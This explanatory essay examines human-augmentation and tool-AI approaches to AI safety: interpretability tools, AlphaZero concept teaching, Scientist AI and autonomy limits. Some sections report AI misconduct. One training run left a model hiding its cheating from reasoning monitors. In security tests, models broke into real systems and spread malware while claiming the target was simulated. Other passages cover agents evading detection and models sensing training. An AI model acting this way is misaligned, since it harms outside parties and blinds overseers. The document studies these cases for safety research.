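Debate researchers primarily want a verdict from the judge, and anything else the judge learns is an extra benefit. Others have tried to make learning the main goal by building tools that help people better understand AI or what it has learned. This approach applies Engelbart's bootstrapping to AI safety, in a cycle in which researchers would use AI to understand AI, then use that understanding to build better tools.

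### A font tool and its critic

The clearest link back to Engelbart is *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017), an essay in *Distill*, an online journal that explained machine learning with interactive diagrams. Carter and Nielsen start from his 1962 report and place their work in its tradition. They thought most AI research was about "outsourcing cognition", in which a person asks a machine a question and takes its answer. They preferred "cognitive transformation", in which people learn new concepts and operations from a machine and then think with them. Descartes gave mathematicians a similar new way to think when he showed how to express geometry in algebra.

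The main example in "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" is a tool for designing fonts. A letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a model trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw one from 40. The tool calculates boldness by averaging those 40 numbers over some bold fonts and subtracting the average for ordinary ones. Adding the difference to another font makes it bolder. When the model makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down to keep the hole open, whereas a simple program that thickened every line would soon fill the hole in. Professional designers also move the crossbar down, but nobody programmed the model to do it.

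Carter and Nielsen hoped that users would absorb principles like this one. Bret Victor, an interface designer who read a draft, was unconvinced. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) asked whether the tool gave users the bold font or the knowledge of how to make one. He argued that an augmenting tool must improve people's understanding of their subject. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay, who compared a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's effort, with a car, which lets the muscles wither.

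The font tool fails this test, because someone could make letters bolder repeatedly without noticing the crossbar. The published essay partly concedes this, describing the principle as "merely implicit in the model" and saying that a better tool would show it to the user.

Victor also questioned the essay's claim that augmentation and AI had often competed for money and talent. He could not think offhand of any funding that had moved from one to the other. Grudin's example of the National Science Foundation in the early 1990s seems to be such a case, but people often repeat the claim without giving an example.

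### How much of this reached interpretability

*Distill* published some of the best-known early work on interpretability, including pictures of what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Carter edited the journal with Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2016 list of safety problems, and they wrote several of the interpretability articles together. At least one person therefore worked in both traditions, but no one has shown a similar overlap for iterated amplification.

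The essay establishes only that Engelbart inspired its ideas about interfaces. It does not present interpretability as a way to make AI safe, and its test of success is whether a tool helps people "think and create in new ways". Its acknowledgements thank Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, but a conversation is weak evidence that either side influenced the other.

One passage does come close to safety. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Carter and Nielsen wrote that finding such errors takes careful auditing, and that it was not yet clear how to make the audits exhaustive. An artist can tolerate missing some of these errors, but a safety researcher looking for one dangerous tendency in a model cannot, so an explanation that is good enough for creative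 work may be inadequate for an audit.

They also imagined a loop in which better tools for thought would speed up AI development, which would lead to better tools. They called this loop extremely speculative. The loop would help safety only if people's understanding of AI improved at least as fast as the AI did.

### Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess offered a stricter test of whether people can learn something new from a machine, because chess puzzles have definite answers and experts' skill is well measured, whereas *Distill*'s readers could judge a font by eye. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts inside DeepMind's program, which learned by playing itself, without seeing human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked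 for concepts that people did not already have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and at each position its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one. They then looked for a vector *v*, a set of weights on those numbers, that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at every step:

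minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small sets most of the weights to zero, which makes the vector more likely to pick out one idea rather than a mixture.

Each vector is only a candidate concept. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because grandmasters' games represented those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's did. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would remain.

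Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles without help, usually four per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
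| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened the enemy king just enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later. Players know each idea separately, but the combination goes against what they learn about the value of a queen. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four after studying it.

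The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and an ordinary calculation from those counts gives a standard error of about 0.3 or more. Even with that larger error, the gain is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

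The study also had no human comparison group. The weaker versions of AlphaZero learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may partly have learned to expect strange answers. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves.

For safety, the selection of concepts matters more than the scores. The method deliberately keeps concepts that are easy to teach, but a supervisor might need to know one that is hard to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts in the early layers of another grandmaster-level program with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which do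 more to produce its strong play. If other systems are similar, the parts that matter most to their decisions may be the least like human thinking.

Safety researchers noticed the grandmaster experiment for a different reason. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connected it to methods for finding out what a model knows without human labels. Such methods would be valuable for a system that knows things no person could label.

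### Models that teach people about themselves

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from moves alone. Been Kim, one of the chess researchers, and several colleagues later proposed that a language model should teach through conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) defines agentic interpretability by what each side learns about the other. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and takes the initiative in explaining. The person gradually builds a better picture of how the model works.

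One of their imagined examples continues the chess experiment. A model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It names a new concept "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just within the player's reach, and answers questions. In another example, a model that has read a project's whole history of experiments and failures can point out a pattern that the project's developers have missed.

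These are proposals, not results, but their purpose is very close to Engelbart's. Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake as well as for finding faults, because without it people will fall further behind the machines. They think the work should start now, while models are mostly cooperative.

They acknowledge that this condition is also the main objection. A deceptive model could leave out what matters, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. A model that kept a running estimate of what its user did not know would also be well placed to mislead that user. As a partial answer, they suggest that researchers change a model's internals while it explains what is happening. A false explanation would then have to agree with evidence the researchers could see.

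The method is also hard to test because the person is part of it. Two users will ask different questions and get different lessons. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for people. Debate researchers have made the same substitution, but here it risks defeating the purpose, because a lesson that works on a model may not work on a person.

### What happened when training touched the written reasoning

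Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers already have an easy way to follow it. A person or another model can read this "chain of thought", and researchers have caught models planning to cheat on tasks this way. But penalising a model whenever it writes down such a plan can teach it to stop writing the plan down.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. By the end of it, words connected with cheating were 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions had risen by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures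 come from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and cheating rose in proportion to the signs of it, to 126. Cheating that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 cases to 46, while cheating that it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

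In a similar run, Google calculated the penalty without the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This makes the penalty the most likely cause. Bainbridge had warned engineers about controllers that hide a growing fault from the operator by compensating for it, and here the training process hid the fault.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. The British government's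 AI Security Institute found the same trend in its pre-release tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Cyborgism

Some researchers wanted to use language models without turning them into agents. In early 2023 Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus proposed "cyborgism", in which a person thinks with a language model and supplies all the goals. *the compleat cybornaut*, a guide for newcomers, records that participants in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for safety researchers, worked on cyborgism that year.

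Kees and janus preferred base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model drifts off the subject and has no stable aims. Developers treat these traits as faults and train them away, but the cyborgists saw focus and stable aims as parts of a dangerous agent. They wanted to leave these out of the model and have a person supply them, keeping the model on task while it produced wide-ranging and strange text.

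Their main tool was Loom, an interface that displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user can follow promising branches, prune the others and return to any earlier point. With practice, the user also gets a feel for how the model behaves. Loom therefore has a stronger case for passing Victor's test than the font tool does, although the evidence is mostly testimony from enthusiasts.

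The main objection to cyborgism is that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is in control. Suppose a user chooses among three continuations of 100 words each, ten times in a row. The user has picked one of 59,049 possible texts, but the model has written all 1,000 words. If none of the options contained the idea the user needed, careful choosing would not have produced it. The user might also come to want whatever the model tends to offer. Kees and janus meant the person to do all the steering, so proponents need a way to measure how much the person steers before they can claim that cyborgism is safer.

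Tools like Loom could also help people build more powerful AI. Gwern's economic argument applies here too, because a person who has to read every branch will be slower than an agent that does not wait for anyone.

### AI for human reasoning

Some broader projects aim to help people reason better about any difficult question, including what to do about AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. AI tools for reasoning can help people make forecasts, trace claims to their evidence or find agreements that several parties would accept. Better forecasts could help safety researchers judge which dangers are close and which can wait.

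Forecasting has an advantage over most of this work because forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a class of events happens 80 per cent of the time, a person who always forecasts 50 per cent will score 0.25, and an AI system that always forecasts 80 per cent will average 0.16.

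A person can get a better score by copying the AI's forecast without learning why the events happen, so a better score does not show that their own reasoning has improved. Researchers could check by taking the AI away and asking for new forecasts, similar to a test Bastani and colleagues ran with mathematics students. Without such a test, a programme meant to improve people's reasoning may end up replacing it with the AI's.

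That measurement problem can be remedied. The more fundamental objection is that better reasoning helps everyone. A tool that predicts which experiments will succeed is as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safe. Its designers can give safety researchers an advantage by offering them early access or by focusing on questions that matter mostly for safety, but that advantage is only temporary.

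### Making people more intelligent first

Yudkowsky has proposed the most ambitious version of augmentation. He would stop the race to superintelligence and use biology to make some people much more intelligent, so that they could work on alignment. He thinks the problem may be too hard for today's researchers, and that better software would not change this. He made a similar argument about Engelbart in 2008, saying that bootstrapping left the human brain as it was.

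The project is attractive because it would start with minds whose values other people roughly share and understand. Biologists would have to make those minds more capable. Computer scientists who want AI to do the work have capable machines but must make them trustworthy.

The main objection to the proposal is that it would take too long. If parents selected or edited embryos for intelligence today, the children would need about two decades to grow up and more time to become researchers. Methods that worked on adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that they could raise intelligence by a large amount. The proposal therefore depends on governments stopping the development of superintelligence for decades.

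Critics also question whether enhanced people would keep their values. If large gains in intelligence leave values intact, that is encouraging for AI as well, and AI is easier to study. Researchers can copy a model, test it thousands of times and restrict it in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. This is a good argument against assuming that enhancement is safe, but it is weaker for modest enhancement, because very intelligent people already exist and their intelligence does not seem to make their values alien to everyone else.

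### Having AI do the alignment research

The leading laboratories have mostly chosen a different plan. In 2022 OpenAI announced that it would train AI systems to do alignment research, while people spent more of their time reviewing the results. It argued that evaluating such research is much easier than producing it, especially when AI helps with the evaluation. The following year it set a goal of building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

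Another argument for using AI in safety research is speed. If AI accelerates the research that makes AI more capable, safety researchers who work without it will fall behind. AI systems can also work in large numbers, and they don't need years to grow up as people do.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers want to be prepared if near-future Gemini models drive AI research directly. They also write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will substantially accelerate AI research that progress in aligning today's models will carry over. They have therefore changed their approach and now work closely with the teams that build Gemini. On this view, people only have to align the next models well enough to trust them with part of the work of aligning later systems.

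Google had not reached that point by October 2026. Its safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. These findings cover only Google's own research, so they are little evidence of how fast others are moving.

The cyborgists object to this plan because a model may already be a threat by the time it is a good enough researcher. To do original alignment research, it must plan, keep to a goal and notice its own mistakes, and these are the abilities that make an agent dangerous. Google DeepMind's answer is to align each model before relying on it. This is sensible if testing reveals the model's faults, but less reassuring given the training run in which cheating increased as the model wrote less about it.

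### Whether people must understand the results

Both sides want people to check research done by AI, but they disagree about how much of it a person has to understand before trusting it. The answer depends on the kind of result.

Reviewers may need to understand only what a mathematical theorem states, because a computer can check every step of the proof. They need to understand more about an experiment, but other researchers can repeat it and see whether they get the same result. If an AI researcher reports that a training method will keep a future model honest even when that model is more capable than any tested so far, nobody knows how to state this as a theorem, and nobody can run the experiment yet. Reviewers have only the argument, and they have to understand it well enough to notice what is missing, which Ought's judges failed to do with a film review.

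OpenAI's premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it holds well for proofs, fairly well for experiments and poorly for the claims about future systems that safety most depends on. AI critics can help evaluate those claims too, but then people have to decide whether to trust the critics.

Checking a sample of AI results is more likely to catch widespread errors than a single flaw. Suppose AI produces 400 results, and people have time to understand 20 chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 contain honest mistakes, the reviewers have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would warn them to look further. If a deceptive model has planted a single flaw, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. So people who expect AI to make honest mistakes can reasonably accept much less human understanding of its research than people who expect sabotage.

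### Whether there is time to understand them

The other disagreement is about time. The chess experiment suggests that teaching can be slow even under good conditions. Four of the world's best players each studied three or four concepts in a game they had played since childhood, and afterwards they still missed more than half the puzzles. Alignment researchers would have to learn from systems that change every few months, in a field without agreed puzzles or solutions.

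A small group of researchers could concentrate on the few results that a decision to release a model depends on, instead of trying to learn everything. Tools that explain those results would be more useful than tools that explain whatever is easiest to teach. A laboratory could also decide how long to wait before acting on a result, so it partly controls how much time researchers have to understand it.

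People who think that understanding is necessary, and that there is time for it, have good reason to invest in these tools now. Those who think it is unnecessary can support automated research at full speed. People who think it is necessary but that current plans leave no time for it are in the hardest position. Better tools might help them a little, but their view mainly implies that development should slow down, which is why Yudkowsky's proposal for enhancing people begins with a halt.

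## Proposals since 2025 to build capable AI that does not act on its own

Yudkowsky proposes stopping work on superintelligence until smarter people can take it up. Three less restrictive proposals from early 2025 would let developers keep building very capable AI, provided it did not act on its own or acted only within limits set by people. Karnofsky made a similar proposal in 2012, when most software still worked as a tool. By 2025 the leading companies were selling agents, so anyone who preferred tools was asking them to give up a product they already sold.

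### A scale of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, a programmer has fixed every step and the model only supplies text. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code.

| Level | What the model controls | In the clinic | What can newly go wrong |
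|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own text | Summarises messages for a receptionist | A summary leaves out a symptom |
| Router | Which of the programmer's paths to take | Sorts messages into urgent and routine | An urgent message waits until Monday |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and on what | Looks up records and sends replies | One patient gets another's test results |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Rebooks appointments until the week fits | One wrong booking causes twenty more |
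| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a script to reorganise the records | It does something no programmer provided for |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Each level of autonomy keeps the risks of the levels below it and adds its own. They grant that autonomy can bring speed and convenience, but they worry most about safety. In their example, from 1980, American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found it was false.

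Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe who approves a decision, while Mitchell and colleagues' five describe what the model can make a computer do. A coding agent that has to ask before it runs each script is at the top of Mitchell's scale but only at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so a literal ban on the top level of Mitchell's scale would cover ordinary products. Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that write and run code without constraints set by people, and they want developers to keep some human control at every level. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the constraints, which the five levels do not describe.

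### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025, Anthony Aguirre (2023) treats autonomy as only part of the danger. Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in one field. A self-driving car acts alone but only drives. A chatbot can be intelligent and general but still wait for instructions. People have to supply what each system lacks, so they keep a part in the work. A system with all three properties could do the whole job, and Aguirre expects such systems to replace people.

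He would prevent this mainly by limiting computation. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model, roughly fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. Systems that were weak, narrow or passive would face lighter rules.

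Computation is easier to limit than autonomy, because a developer can add autonomy to a finished model in an afternoon, while a large training run needs many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But a cap on computation restricts powerful tools as well as powerful agents. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained at the cap will match one that would once have needed eight times as much.

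Aguirre answers the obvious objections on the website for Keep the Future Human. He concedes that the limits would require international cooperation, "but less than one might think", and argues that they would leave room for an enormous AI industry. People could also decide to go further later, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. This is one of the proposal's strengths, because people can lift a cap that proves too cautious but may not be able to recall an AGI.

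### How Scientist AI would work

Mitchell and Aguirre mostly describe what developers should not build, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes what they could build instead. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, helped pioneer the neural networks behind today's AI. He and his colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

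It has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes explanations for the available data and gives each one a weight:

weight of an explanation ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the explanation is true

An explanation that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, so it has to fit the data 1,024 times better to reach the same weight. The world model keeps every explanation that remains plausible, not just the best one.

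The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the explanations according to their weights. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well. One implies that a new drug is harmless, and the other implies a 40 per cent chance of liver damage. The inference machine gives an estimate of 20 per cent. Ordinary training might produce a model that relied only on the first explanation and gave an estimate of zero.

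Nobody can list every possible explanation, so a neural network has to approximate the average. For a consistent question there is only one correct probability, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their system to become safer as it grows, and agents to become more dangerous. As of 2025, researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown how to scale them up.

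Scientist AI would also distinguish what people write from what is true. If a document states that a bridge is safe, the system would record that somebody wrote this and treat the bridge's safety as a separate question, because the writer may have been lying or mistaken. A language model instead learns to continue the document as its writer would, and Bengio and colleagues think it can pick up the goals and deceptions of human writers in the process.

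Gwern had argued that a system learns better when it can choose what to test. Scientist AI could choose the experiment whose result would best distinguish between the remaining explanations, and people would run it.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if the estimate passed a threshold. Because safety rules are often ambiguous, it could also reject an action that broke a rule on at least one plausible reading.

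### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build this system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not yet decided what its final product would be. In September, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

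LawZero has so far mainly published theory. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a "Predictor" that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. A wrapper program then decides whether to release the number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The system then estimates the risk of harm with and without showing the user that figure. If the answer would raise the risk to 30 per cent, the user gets no prediction.

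The most important rule is that the Predictor's training signal may depend on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, but never on what happens after somebody reads an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero wants to avoid rewarding the Predictor for making its own forecasts come true, as a footballer could by forecasting that his team will lose and then playing badly.

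They also present a mathematical argument that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many separate questions. Few of the networks that training could start from would do this, and nothing in the training would push a network towards it. The argument depends on its assumptions, above all that such networks are rare, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

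One of LawZero's experiments on existing models suggests a problem with relying on testing. According to LawZero's *Research* page, researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model read a particular sentence. The models could often identify the sentence perfectly. Developers have used the same kind of switching off during training, so a model might use it to tell whether it is being trained, and behave differently afterwards.

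### Four break-ins during security tests

Some evidence bearing on the argument about autonomy came in September 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

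The models responded differently to signs that they had reached the real internet. One recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. Another wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from various points in the record, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

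In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers edited the record to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

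These incidents show that an agent can do serious damage without any goal of its own. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide. Wiener's bottle factory is a closer comparison than Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. The incidents also strengthen the case for limiting what a model can reach, since Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The case for having a person approve each step is weaker, because although a fresh reviewer might well have noticed that a target was real, few people would still be reading carefully after 30 hours.

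The incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, though that may be partly because models rarely had the opportunity. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would do outside a simulation.

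Other incidents that year were harder to blame on a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. Hugging Face, where Mitchell's group had written its warning, was the victim of an incident involving OpenAI's models. Anthropic has asked METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's four cases independently, so Anthropic's account may change again.

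Anthropic's monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The Scientist AI guardrail is supposed to avoid this error by recording that the agent had written "this is a simulation" and separately estimating whether that was true. If it works as designed, it should have caught the incident, but LawZero has not yet published a test on a record like this one.

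### How an adviser becomes an agent

The simplest objection to Scientist AI is that anyone can turn it into an agent. A short program can query the system for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed in the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves, and propose having another copy of the system check each answer and withhold the dangerous ones. That works only while the owner leaves the check in place, and someone who stole the system could remove it. The researchers accept this, and write that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

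LawZero also intends to build such loops. Bengio and colleagues would put any goals into separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each action. LawZero therefore aims less to do without agents than to keep their goals visible. This would be an improvement on a neural network whose goals nobody can read. But LawZero's safety argument covers only the Predictor, and limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just under the limit has about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The designers would have to set a much stricter threshold or cap the total risk for the whole job.

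### When a forecast changes what happens

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month. If depositors read that the chance is 5 per cent, they leave their money in the bank, and it is fairly safe. If they read 90 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Both forecasts can be accurate, so a system trained only to be accurate could give either, and its answer would affect whether the bank fails.

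Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should instead estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one answer, say 10 per cent. But publishing that figure might frighten enough depositors to raise the true chance to 25 per cent. The guardrail is supposed to detect the difference and withhold the forecast. This answer to the objection is consistent, but the system would tend to withhold its forecasts when they mattered most.

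This reply removes a problem Yudkowsky identified in 2012, that a tool rewarded for what its users do next would have an incentive to slant its answers. People could still rely too much on truthful answers. For example, a government that always followed the Predictor's advice would have handed its decisions to a system with no goals.

### Rivals who build agents anyway

If one company gives up agents, its competitors can take its customers. Gwern predicted this in 2016, arguing that a person who checks every action slows the work down. Scientist AI partly avoids this problem when used as a guardrail, because it checks actions automatically. It might even appeal to companies that sell agents, since it could block an expensive mistake. A system that only advises people has no such advantage over an agent.

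Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail partly because others may build agents. They also hope that governments will agree on limits more easily if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits. But they say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That would be hard to achieve for an organisation that had 40 staff in July 2026, even with $300 million. In the short term, it plans to adapt existing language models, which imitate people, something the full design is meant to avoid.

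Aguirre attacks the incentive to race instead. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, a country that wins the race gains nothing, because its agents end up with the power. This argument could persuade a government that expects superintelligence soon and doubts that anyone can control it, but it would not persuade a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, or a company that wants to sell slightly better agents next year.

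### The dispute of November 2026

In late November, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI and how much they should ever hand over to it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's rivals, Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

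Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

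Amodei separates governing people from doing tasks. His examples of tasks, reported in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks giving AI more freedom is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save lives. But he would not let AI govern, even for the sake of efficiency. Like Weizenbaum's objection to handing judgement to computers, his objection applies no matter how much machines improve.

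The best argument for handing over some public decisions is that people make them badly. If an AI system could allocate hospital beds so that fewer patients died, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths. But people would have to know that its decisions were better, and they would need a way to take the job back if those decisions turned out to be wrong. Bainbridge had already doubted that an operator could check a computer chosen because it decides better than the operator. None of the executives publicly defended a complete handover, so the dispute did little to test the argument for one.

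The distinction between tasks and government is also hard to draw. A welfare office that lets AI decide each claim has delegated many tasks, but the claimants would reasonably feel that AI was governing part of their lives. Anthropic faces a similar problem. It said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September and was speeding up development of its next model. Each piece of code is a task, and together they help determine what the next model will be like. Amodei seems to recognise the difficulty, because he also suggested limiting AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. And in all four break-ins, the models were working on tasks that people had given them, which is where Amodei is more willing to give AI freedom.

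## Whether people working with AI still do better than AI alone

Amodei would let AI do many tasks from start to finish. People who favour augmentation as a safety strategy want a person to stay involved, and they usually hope that the person will also improve the result. If so, a company gets better work as well as more oversight, but if the person makes the result worse, somebody has to decide whether the oversight is worth the loss in quality.

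Much of the evidence for augmentation compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it cannot show whether people with AI do better than AI alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 tumours, an AI system finds 90, and the two together find 85. The hospital could truthfully report that AI helped its radiologist find 15 more tumours, but the AI alone would have found five more than the pair did. The pair would have to find more than 90 to show complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone.

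### Chess after Deep Blue

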